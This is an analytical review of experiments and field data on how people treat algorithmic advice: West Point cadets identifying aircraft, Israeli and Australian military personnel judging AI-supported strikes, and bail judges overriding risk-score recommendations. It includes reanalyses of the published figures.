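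To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the matched public in 9.0%. In a logistic model that adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice. None of those five variables was a statistically significant predictor.

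That is weak evidence that the other characteristics don't matter. In the model, the effect of AI background could only be a straight line, so the analysis could miss an effect that rises and then falls. Practice accuracy came from five two-choice trials, and someone guessing would get four or five right about 19% of the time.

The trust index averages responses to seven statements, so it can hide differences in the one belief that affects whether a person switches. Cadets and the public had nearly the same average (0.61 and 0.59), but they differed sharply on whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, the statement most relevant to taking advice. Among the public, agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement exceeded agreement by 7. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers.

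### Recounting the trials

The logistic model estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, about twice the 3.9% and 9.0% above. The difference appears to come from the denominators. The lower figures divide by all easy trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, while the model uses only trials with wrong advice.

Even that denominator is too large, because it includes trials in which the AI only repeated the participant's own mistake. The paper's tables don't give the number of trials in which wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer. The estimates below assume that half the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in practice:

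| Easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice (estimate) | 258 | 796 |
| Wrong advice against a correct first answer (estimate) | 199 | 414 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Switches as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches as a share of wrong advice | 8% | 18% |
| Switches as a share of wrong advice against a correct first answer | 10% | 35% |

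Time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than during practice. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 60%, their last figure would rise to about 13%, still far below the public's. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often therefore still holds, and the published percentages probably understate the gap. But many of the people counted in the 35% were correct only by luck and had little reason to stick with their answer.

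The finding on algorithm aversion does not hold up. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and report it in 229 of the 516 cadet trials (44.4%) and 718 of the public's 1,592 (45.1%). They say they included only trials where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easy trials, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so about 524 easy trials came with AI advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of those trials, or 262, regardless of the cadets' accuracy. The table's total of 516 is close to the full 524.

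Most of the 229 "rejections" are probably cases of agreement, because the paper counts advice as followed only when the participant switched to it. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed counts as algorithm-averse. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and kept the answer counts as having correctly rejected bad advice. Right advice would have appeared in about 258 of the cadets' trials. It would have contradicted them in about 59 of those at their practice accuracy, and in only about 129 even if they had all been guessing.

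Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the system. Counting agreement as rejection is a separate problem, and it undermines their conclusions that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that cadets were about as averse as the public. The cadets' true rate of rejecting correct advice could be higher or lower than the public's. Other soldiers may well be averse to algorithms. An experiment with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found such aversion in strike decisions, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

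The switching rates are inconsistent as well. The text gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the matched public, but the summary tables give 14% and 23%. Counting trials without advice as non-switches would lower the tables' figures only to about 12% and 20%. Leaving the harder trials out of the text's figures doesn't explain the gap either. The public would then have had to switch in about 34% of the harder trials, but the 2022 survey found only a small difference between easy and hard trials.

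The lower figures might count only switches to wrong advice, which could be about half of all switches, though the paper doesn't define them that way. If so, the cadets' 8.5% and 4.6% would mean that the better description made them follow wrong advice more often, which would suggest poor judgement. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 0.6 times as often as the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates.

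### Training, selection and the three-year gap

Defense One (2026) reported the study as evidence that West Point cadets "can be trained" to be more appropriately sceptical of AI. This fits the earlier argument in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. The cadet paper itself suggests that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but says that the study cannot definitively prove this.

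The study can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Nobody tested the cadets before they arrived at West Point, and there was no comparison group of similar cadets without the training. All cadets study AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was the relationship between humans and machines in war. But West Point also chooses whom to admit, and fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

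Kahn and colleagues' table of switching rates shows that cadets switched about half as often as the public, whether the advice came from an AI or a human, but they don't pursue this pattern. If lessons about AI had made cadets sceptical of AI in particular, the gap should be wider for AI advice. Whatever made the cadets different seems to have affected how they treated advice in general. Training could still be the cause, since officers learn to make decisions and stand by them, but so could skill at the task or paying attention.

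Inattention could explain much of the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets answered at the request of their course director, while commercial polling firms recruited the public. A person who clicks at random changes their answer half the time. If a quarter of the public had clicked at random and the rest had switched at the cadets' rate of 14%, the public's overall rate would be 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 14%, or 23%, which matches the figure in the summary table. There is no direct evidence that a quarter of the public clicked at random, but practice scores close to chance make it a serious possibility.

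The two groups also differed in ways other than age and university attendance, on which they were matched. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the matched public, and in the 2022 survey women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after AI advice. That would account for about one point of the nine-point gap between 14% and 23%. The cadets' higher practice scores would account for about another 1.4 points, also based on the 2022 estimates. The cadets all attended an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries.

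The cadets took part three years after the public survey, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on technological knowledge, and because it is unclear that the average person's understanding of AI has changed much. The first argument is right about identifying the pictures, but people's willingness to take advice from something called AI may well have changed. They also accept that some of the cadets' higher AI background comes from the spread of AI tools since 2022. A better defence is that cadets also switched less than the public for a human analyst, by a similar margin, which a change in attitudes to AI wouldn't explain.

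Greater knowledge of AI is also not a convincing explanation for why the cadets switched much less than the public. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the matched public, and Kahn and colleagues say this puts them further along the curve towards well-judged reliance. But on the curve fitted to the 2022 survey, switching peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so that curve gives no reason to expect cadets to switch less. The comparison is rough, because the later paper weights the parts of the score differently and adds technical degrees.

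A randomised trial could settle the question by training some cadets first and testing both groups before the rest are trained. This might be possible in West Point's existing courses. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the academy's philosophy course was trying out software that teaches responsible decisions about autonomous weapons. This classroom trial cannot explain the cadets' survey results, because it took place nearly a year after the survey.

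### From groups to individuals

Even if the cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, individual cadets may differ widely, as Schuler's students did. The rise from 4.6% to 8.5% with a better description could mean that every cadet became slightly more willing to switch, or that one in ten became 39 percentage points more willing while the others ignored the description. The difference would matter to an officer supervising a watch, because in the second case nearly all of the unit's response to the system's reputation would come from a few people.

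Ten trials per person are too few to tell these possibilities apart by looking at individuals. Each participant received advice on about nine of them. If every cadet had the same 6.5% chance of switching, about 55% of them would never switch. At the 14% rate in the summary table, about a quarter would never switch. There is even less data per person on automation bias, because wrong advice from an AI came up in only two of the nine conditions, so each person received it about once over five easy trials.

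The pooled data could reveal more about how much people differ than either paper reports. The 2022 survey recorded about 80,000 decisions made after advice. A hierarchical model of those decisions could estimate how much people vary in their readiness to switch, and perhaps in their response to the description, though it could reveal little about any one person.

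## Soldiers and officers judging AI-supported strikes

The West Point cadets only had to say whose aeroplane was in a picture. Researchers in Israel and Australia have asked military personnel to decide, with help from AI, whether to use lethal force when a wrong identification could kill civilians. Neither team found that people defer to the AI.

### Approving a strike

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real decision-support system for military targeting. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they report two experiments on how it affected the combat decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would judge target intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers left open whether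 people would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its mistakes.

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were readier to approve a strike based on the work of human analysts than one based on AI output, especially when collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) was high. He reports no evidence of automation bias. He does not give the size of the difference, so it is hard to judge how many real strikes a similar preference would stop.

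A preference for human analysts doesn't rule out automation bias, because people can follow both sources too readily. Suppose both are right 70% of the time and a strike requires 80% certainty. Officers who had no further evidence and approved 95% of the human analysts' targets and 90% of the AI's would favor the humans but still follow the AI far too often. To detect this, researchers have to compare approval rates with what the evidence justified, as well as with approval rates for another source's targets.

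The preference may not be a mistake, either. An officer who has good reason to think human analysts are more accurate should approve more of their targets. Whether the Israeli participants were really algorithm-averse depends on how accurate they could reasonably expect each source to be.

### Why collateral damage widens the gap

Shereshevsky's finding about collateral damage could mean that people trust AI less when more lives are at stake, but the same pattern can appear when their trust doesn't change.

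The acceptance rule described earlier assumed that correct decisions cost nothing. A strike can kill civilians even if the target is right, so the rule needs adjusting. Let V be the military value of destroying the right target, H the expected harm to civilians, and p the probability that the target is right. Approving the strike gains p × V on average and costs H, so an officer should approve only when:

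p > H / V

This simplifies the problem a lot. The law of war forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but it gives no common scale for measuring the two. A strike on the wrong target may also do more harm than H. Still, the rule shows what happens to an officer who always gives human intelligence a 90% chance of being right and AI intelligence an 80% chance:

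| Civilian harm relative to the target's value | Certainty required | Human intelligence (90%) | AI intelligence (80%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | Approve | Approve |
| 85% | 85% | Approve | Reject |
| 95% | 95% | Reject | Reject |

This officer trusts the AI equally in all three cases but treats the two sources differently only in the middle one. If many officers reasoned this way, the gap between how they treated AI and human intelligence would grow as collateral damage rose, then shrink once it was so high that they rejected nearly everything. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants how likely the target was to be correct and checking whether their estimates fell as collateral damage rose.

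The Israeli participants were less inclined to follow AI recommendations when many civilians could die. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes moral buffering, in which operators defer to a system because this spreads the blame and guilt if something goes wrong. If moral buffering were the main influence, participants should have been more inclined to follow the AI in these cases. However, the strikes were simulated, so they had less guilt to avoid.

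### Showing the source data

In their second experiment, the Israeli researchers apparently gave participants some of the data behind each recommendation. According to a reader's comment on the abstract at Schneier on Security, this experiment added three points of source data to the strike scenarios and still compared AI with human analysts. According to the abstract, features explaining the AI's output reduced aversion to it and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated the gap".

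The weaker claim is safer unless the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. Suppose the first experiment found a gap of 10 percentage points and the second found one of 4, each with a standard error of 3. The second gap would not be statistically significant, but that would not show that the gap had disappeared. The fall of 6 points would have a standard error of about 4.2, so it might also be due to chance. If the researchers showed source data in only one experiment, other differences between the two could also have contributed to the fall.

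Source data could narrow the gap without making anyone trust the AI more. For example, an officer might give human intelligence a 90% chance of being right and AI intelligence an 80% chance, or odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the officer then sees source data that independently favour the target by 9 to 1, multiplying the odds gives 81 to 1 and 36 to 1, or about 99% and 97%. The gap falls from ten points to less than two because the officer now has other evidence and depends less on the source's reputation.

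A narrower gap is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose 80 of every 100 AI recommendations are right, and showing the source data raises approval from 60% to 75% for right and wrong ones alike. Officers would approve 12 more correct strikes and 3 more mistaken ones, which could be better or worse depending on the harm to civilians. Showing the data would clearly help if officers approved more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones. To measure this, an experiment has to include recommendations its designers know are wrong, with source data that would let a careful officer spot the errors.

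### Traits that change approval and traits that change the response to AI

The abstract says that trust in military AI varies with "individual predispositions" as well as with the stakes and the interface. A trait can go with approving AI-supported strikes for two quite different reasons, though. The person may be readier to approve any strike, or may be readier to accept AI as a source. These invented approval rates show the difference:

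| Officers | Human intelligence | AI intelligence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less ready to use force | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| More ready to use force | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Less experience with AI | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| More experience with AI | 60% | 60% | None |

Someone who saw only the AI column would find that both traits raised approval by 20 points. The human column shows that readiness to use force has nothing to do with the response to AI here, while experience with AI affects only that response. In a statistical model, this means including an interaction:

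log-odds of approving = constant + a × AI source + b × trait + c × (AI source × trait)

The coefficient b measures how much the trait raises approval of strikes based on human intelligence, and c measures how much it changes the effect of the AI source. A commander looking for operators likely to override a decision-support system would need c, because selecting on b would pick out people who are cautious or aggressive about strikes in general.

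Estimating c, the amount by which a trait changes the response to AI, takes far more data. Suppose 1,000 people each judge one strike, half with AI intelligence and half with human intelligence, and about half of them approve. The gap in approval between the two sources has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the researchers split the participants into two equal groups by some trait and compare the groups' gaps, the standard error of that comparison is about 6 points. The gaps would have to differ by around 12 points to stand out clearly from chance. An experiment can therefore identify traits that affect approval in general but miss traits that moderately change the response to AI.

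Comparing a group that received AI intelligence with one that received human intelligence also can't show how the AI affected any one person's decision. An officer who rejects an AI-supported strike might have rejected it even if the intelligence had come from a human analyst. To learn more about individuals, researchers can show each person many cases and vary the AI's output from case to case, as the Australian team did.

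### Shooting with labels on the screen

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party by operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. Some civilians in the area carried weapons, so cadets had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a person appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip run out. The researchers counted shooting as correct only if the person was armed.

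Some clips had a text label that imitated the output of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen. The label could be correct or incorrect, and it carried no confidence score. The researchers also varied the person's clothing in the first series and the person's sex in the second. Each cadet saw 12 clips, six from each series.

The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets. The labels still had no significant effect. These are the shares of correct decisions:

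| Footage | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

These figures almost certainly cover both series, although the paper presents them as results for the rifle-and-camera clips alone. They average to 77.6% and 69.4%, the overall rates for the two rounds.

If every cadet had followed every label, accuracy would have been 100% with correct labels and zero with incorrect ones. If each decision is treated as independent, the margins of error allow for a true difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect labels of up to about 11 points with clear footage and 9 points with blurred footage. The labels therefore probably determined no more than about one decision in ten.

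The cadets needed help, particularly with the camera, which had an unusual shape. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' model estimated accuracy in the clear footage at 94% when the object was a rifle and 32% when it was a camera, compared with 87% and 20% in the blurred footage. So most cadets shot the person holding the camera. Because the model used the same label effect for every object, it could have missed a benefit that occurred only in the camera clips, where good advice would have helped most.

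Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to fire. They report that, with clear footage, 96.1% of decisions were correct when the right action was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot. But about half the clips showed an armed person, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of about 82.5%, not 77.6%. The numbers fit if they mean that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were. In that case, the cadets shot about 94% of the armed people and 42% of the unarmed ones, which also agrees with the model. They were therefore too ready to fire, and the labels did little to restrain them.

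Cadets overwhelmingly said they had made the right decision, even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage.

But this system deserved little trust, because the labels it showed were wrong about as often as they were right, making them as uninformative as the advice in the West Point experiment. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. That was a sensible reaction, so the result can't be used to predict how they would treat a more accurate system. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments make the AI right 80% of the time and test displays that show its confidence.

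### What the average could hide

A null average effect can also hide opposite responses. Suppose a fifth of the cadets always did what the label implied, a fifth always did the opposite, and the rest ignored it. Overall accuracy would be the same with correct and incorrect labels, even though the labels determined the decisions of two cadets in five.

A split that extreme would be obvious from each cadet's results, but a milder one would be hard to see because each cadet saw only about four clips with correct labels and four with incorrect ones. Even if labels had no effect on anyone, the difference between a cadet's accuracy with correct labels and with incorrect ones would have a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. Analysts could compare the spread of these differences across all the cadets with the spread expected from chance. The published models estimate only average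 effects, so they don't show how much individuals differed.

The cadets' own reports do suggest mixed responses. After each clip, they said whether they felt the label had affected their decision positively, negatively or not at all. With clear footage and correct labels, they reported no effect 51.8% of the time, a positive effect 29.1% and a negative one 19.1%. With blurred footage and incorrect labels, they reported a negative effect 45.2% of the time and a positive one 22.1%. So they felt that incorrect labels had influenced about two thirds of their decisions on blurred clips, yet those labels did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

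Cadets probably rated a label as positive when it agreed with their own judgement and as negative when it didn't, as Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest. A cadet can find a contradictory label distracting without changing their decision. The reports are therefore some evidence of how cadets felt about the labels, but poor evidence that some cadets followed them while others did the opposite.

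### Stated trust and overrides

The Australian study was a choice experiment, or conjoint analysis, in which researchers vary several attributes and estimate how much each one affects people's choices. Paul Lushenko has used a conjoint survey to study trust in AI among senior US officers. His survey randomly varies the attributes of hypothetical AI systems, whereas the Australian cadets reacted to a person on a screen. A survey like Lushenko's can help planners see which attributes make a system more acceptable to officers, but it is much less useful for predicting when an officer will override one.

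An officer's overall trust in a system doesn't fully determine whether they override it in a particular case. Officers who trust a system equally may still have different thresholds for overriding it, because they weigh the consequences of a mistake differently. An officer who distrusts the system may follow it anyway because there is no time to check or because a superior expects it. Schuler's alarm experiment and the West Point study measured both trust and behaviour, and found only a loose connection between them.

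Averages from a conjoint survey can also mislead. Suppose an attribute raises trust by 5 points for three officers in five and lowers it by 20 points for the other two. Average trust falls by 5 points, although most of the officers prefer a system with that attribute. A military that dropped the attribute because of this average would please the minority who object strongly and slightly reduce everyone else's trust.

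### From a survey to a war

Simulations may reveal little about how officers approve strikes in a war, when they may have little time, many targets and a commander who wants results. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an Israeli officer's claim to have spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target. The claim comes from an investigation whose portrayal of the system Israel disputes. Another reader at Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because researchers were studying them. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues raise the possibility that news about Gaza and Ukraine shaped their own cadets' opinions of military AI.

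Time pressure could change the results considerably. The Australian clips also lasted about 20 seconds, but the cadets had to watch only one person, and some found the clips too long to feel urgent. The researchers think the cadets might have relied more on the labels under more time pressure.

Repeated use also matters, though its effect is harder to predict. Schuler's students developed their habits of following, checking or ignoring an alarm over 100 trials, so a handful of strike scenarios may show only how people respond at first. Officers who notice the system's mistakes may come to distrust it, as the Australian cadets said they did. But an officer who rarely learns whether a strike hit the right person will miss many of those mistakes, and could easily come to trust the system too much.

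Pressure from commanders has a more predictable effect. If rejecting a recommendation carries a personal penalty R, measured on the same scale as V and H, the officer will approve when p > (H − R) / V. In the middle row of the collateral damage table, the officer needed 85% certainty and rejected the AI's target. A penalty worth a tenth of the target's value lowers this threshold to 75%. The officer still thinks the AI is less reliable than a human analyst, but now approves the target whichever of them recommends it.

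The number of recommendations may matter more than any of this. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, argues on theoretical rather than experimental grounds that armed forces have often held back from attacking every lawful target, partly because they lacked the capacity, and that decision-support systems remove this limit. He imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the first group and only 60% of the second, approved strikes would still rise from 80 a year to nearly 11,000. Individual reluctance to accept AI recommendations would do little to offset that increase.

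One option Shereshevsky and Shany consider is presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. The limit would apply to every officer, however much they trusted the system. Shereshevsky acknowledges that tighter rules could encourage the defending side to place its forces among civilians.

These objections limit what the Israeli experiments can predict about war, but the experiments still test a common claim among legal and ethical scholars that people defer to a targeting recommendation because it comes from a machine. In a simulated setting, Israeli personnel preferred human intelligence instead. If officers do approve AI-generated targets with little scrutiny in war, haste, workload, orders or long experience with a particular system seem more likely causes than a general faith in machines. Researchers could test several of these causes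 by giving some participants a strict time limit, a long queue of targets or a commander's quota, and checking whether they still prefer human intelligence.

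## Bail judges who override the same risk score

Records from American bail courts come much closer than the experiments so far to following one person through hundreds of real decisions and checking how they turned out. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or keep them in jail. In many places an algorithm scores the defendant's risk and recommends a decision, which the judge can override. A busy judge decides hundreds of cases, and in some courts the rota assigns cases to judges almost at random. The recommendation changes at a known score, and the records include what released defendants went on to do.

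*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, so chance alone would rarely move a judge's override rate by more than three percentage points. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025, and the published abstract gives the same main results as the working paper.

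### Scores, recommendations and overrides

Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm calculated them by adding up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The recommendation was to detain the defendant if the new-arrest score was 6 and to release them otherwise, sometimes with regular check-ins. The report also contained facts the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge.

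These scores measure the defendant's risk, not the system's confidence that its recommendation is right. Of the defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29% committed misconduct (missed court or were arrested again). So a recommendation to detain doesn't imply that misconduct is more likely than not. The recommendation also reflects the designers' view of how bad misconduct is compared with jailing someone unnecessarily, and a judge who weighs those harms differently may have good reason to override it.

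The judges paid attention to the recommendation. At the score where it changed from release to detain, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points. But the judges still overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall.

Most of these overrides cancelled out in the totals. Judges detained 3,784 people the algorithm recommended releasing and released 3,142 it recommended detaining, so their overall release rate was 83%, close to the recommended 84.5%.

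Individual judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% of defendants to over 95%. The working paper doesn't report how much their override rates vary, but one of its regressions implies a standard deviation of only about three percentage points, some of which is due to chance. Judges can have very different release rates but similar override rates because strict judges override mostly to detain people and lenient judges mostly to release them.

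### Recovering the missing outcomes

These overrides are hard to evaluate because misconduct can be observed only among people the judge released. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody knows whether they would have if released. To estimate how the algorithm would have done on its own, researchers need outcomes for people it would have released but judges detained.

If judges are any good at spotting danger, the defendants they detain are riskier than the ones they release who look similar in the data. Assuming that the two groups are equally risky would therefore make the algorithm look better than it is.

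Angelova and colleagues solved this with a method close to one that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, had developed. It relies on the near-random assignment of cases. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, each judge gets a similar mix of people, so differences between judges' results come from the judges. Here are three invented judges, counting only defendants whom the algorithm would release:

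| Invented judge | Share of this group released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 11% |
| B | 90% | 12% |
| C | 95% | 12.5% |

The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13% for the whole group, including the people whom A, B and C detained. This is therefore also the rate the algorithm would have had if it had made the decisions.

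The next step is to compare each judge with the algorithm. Suppose the group above makes up 85% of all defendants. A hypothetical judge D also releases 85% of her defendants, but not the same ones the algorithm would, and 15% of those she releases commit misconduct. Her choices therefore produce a misconduct rate two points higher than the algorithm's.

It would be unfair to hold a stricter judge to the same 13%. If judge E releases only 70% of defendants, the right comparison is with an algorithm that releases only the 70% with the lowest scores. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the extrapolation at nine different score cutoffs and joined up the results. For each judge they then calculated:

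effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A judge who is stricter than the system's designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets a zero, because the method doesn't count a different operator threshold as a mistake. She gets a positive number only if the people she releases are riskier than those the algorithm would have chosen to release, and a negative number if they are safer.

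### Most overrides made decisions worse

On average, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm at those release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

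The 90% figure includes a correction for chance. In the raw data, only 76% of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm. But some judges had few cases, so their rates were noisy, and some had a lower rate than the algorithm by luck. The correction pulls noisy rates towards the judges' average, which was well above the algorithm's rate. A different correction gave 92%.

The differences between judges seem to be real. Angelova and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases, for the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half. A judge who looked one point worse in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second. With noise removed, the correlation between the two halves was 0.64.

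That still isn't enough to pick out individuals reliably. Before the noise was removed, results from the first half explained only 8% of the variation in the second half. Even with three years of records, a chief judge who wanted to let only the best six judges override the algorithm could not confidently identify them.

### Similar override rates, different results

To find out what good judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into a "high-skill" group of 19 and a "low-skill" group of 43. The high-skill group contains all those whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it must include quite a few who probably did worse.

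The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often. They released similar shares of defendants at every risk score and reacted similarly when the recommendation changed to detain. They also differed little in how they used the information that went into the score. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than one with the same score who was not.

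Angelova and colleagues then built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. They used it to estimate what would have happened if the judges had always followed their usual pattern. This splits each group's results into a part that comes from the pattern and a part that comes from departing from it:

| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
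| --- | --- | --- |
| Total difference | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| From their usual use of the algorithm's inputs | +0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| From everything else | −1.7 points | +2.8 points |

Nearly all of the gap is in the last row. Both groups would have done slightly worse than the algorithm if they had stuck to their usual patterns. Departing from those patterns improved the high-skill judges' results and worsened the low-skill judges' results. The gap is exaggerated because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared, so lucky judges were more likely to end up in the high-skill group.

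Angelova and colleagues conclude that high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used private information, meaning facts the judge could see but the algorithm didn't use. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges, although an address only weakly predicted misconduct. High-skill judges put more weight on violent charges, which did predict misconduct.

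Low-skill judges also seemed to overreact after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Usually a different judge had released that person, so the case provided almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.064).

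In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, high-skill judges were more likely to give weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less likely to give weight to race and gender. These differences are rough estimates because so few judges responded.

A supervisor could not have seen this from override rates alone. In one regression, each additional percentage point of overrides was associated with a misconduct rate 0.2 points higher relative to the algorithm, but the association was not statistically significant and explained only 6% of the variation between judges. Frequent overriders may have a weak tendency to do worse, but retraining all of them would include some of the best judges and miss many of the worst.

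### Which traits went with skill

The judges' skill had no statistically significant relationship with their experience, sex, race or political party, or with whether they had a law degree or had been a prosecutor.

Judges who had been police officers were the exception. They were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates relative to the algorithm were 2.5 points higher than other judges'. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives.

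This finding rests on very few judges. The published coefficient matches one high-skill judge among ten former officers and 18 among the other 52, so one more high-skill former officer would have shrunk the gap from 25 percentage points to about 15. The result for misconduct rates is firmer because it uses each judge's performance instead of a yes-or-no label. Still, this evidence would be a poor basis for deciding who may override.

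High-skill judges also tended to have smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. That counts against the idea that low-skill judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

### How far to trust the estimates

The results depend on the extrapolation, which is less reliable the further it extends. It doesn't have to extend far here, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have.

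The average result also passes a rough check that doesn't need the extrapolation. Among people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, judges released 28,208, of whom 14% committed misconduct, and detained 3,784. Following the algorithm would have meant releasing all of them, which is about as many people as the judges released overall. For the algorithm's misconduct rate to match the judges' 15.9%, about 30% of the 3,784 detained people would have had to commit misconduct. That is twice the rate among people with similar scores whom judges released, and about the same as the rate among released defendants with the highest scores. The detained group had longer criminal records than the released group, so their risk was probably above 14%, but 30% seems too high.

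Angelova and colleagues reran the analysis in many ways. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm held up fairly well, but the share who did worse than random did not:

| Version of the analysis | Worse than the algorithm | Worse than random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight-line extrapolation | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
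| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Defendants charged with felonies | 78% | 14% |

Releasing defendants at random gives the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, so the random benchmark depends on the estimated risk of all defendants, including the high-scoring ones whom judges often detained. That estimate is 14.7%, with a standard error of one percentage point. The judges' rate of 15.9% is slightly more than one standard error above it.

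The 14.7% random benchmark also implies that only about 9% of the people whom judges detained would have committed misconduct if released, which seems too low. Of those detainees, 42% had the highest risk score, and released people with similar scores had a misconduct rate of 29%. At that rate, the highest-risk group alone would bring the rate for all detainees to 12%, even if none of the others committed misconduct. The true benchmark is therefore probably somewhat higher, and fewer than 70% of judges probably did worse than it. The claim that most judges could have done better by deciding at random is much less well supported than the claim that most did worse than the algorithm.

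The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what a good decision is. In this city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the assumption is more reasonable here than in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. But a judge might still tolerate missed court dates and care mainly about violence. When Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did.

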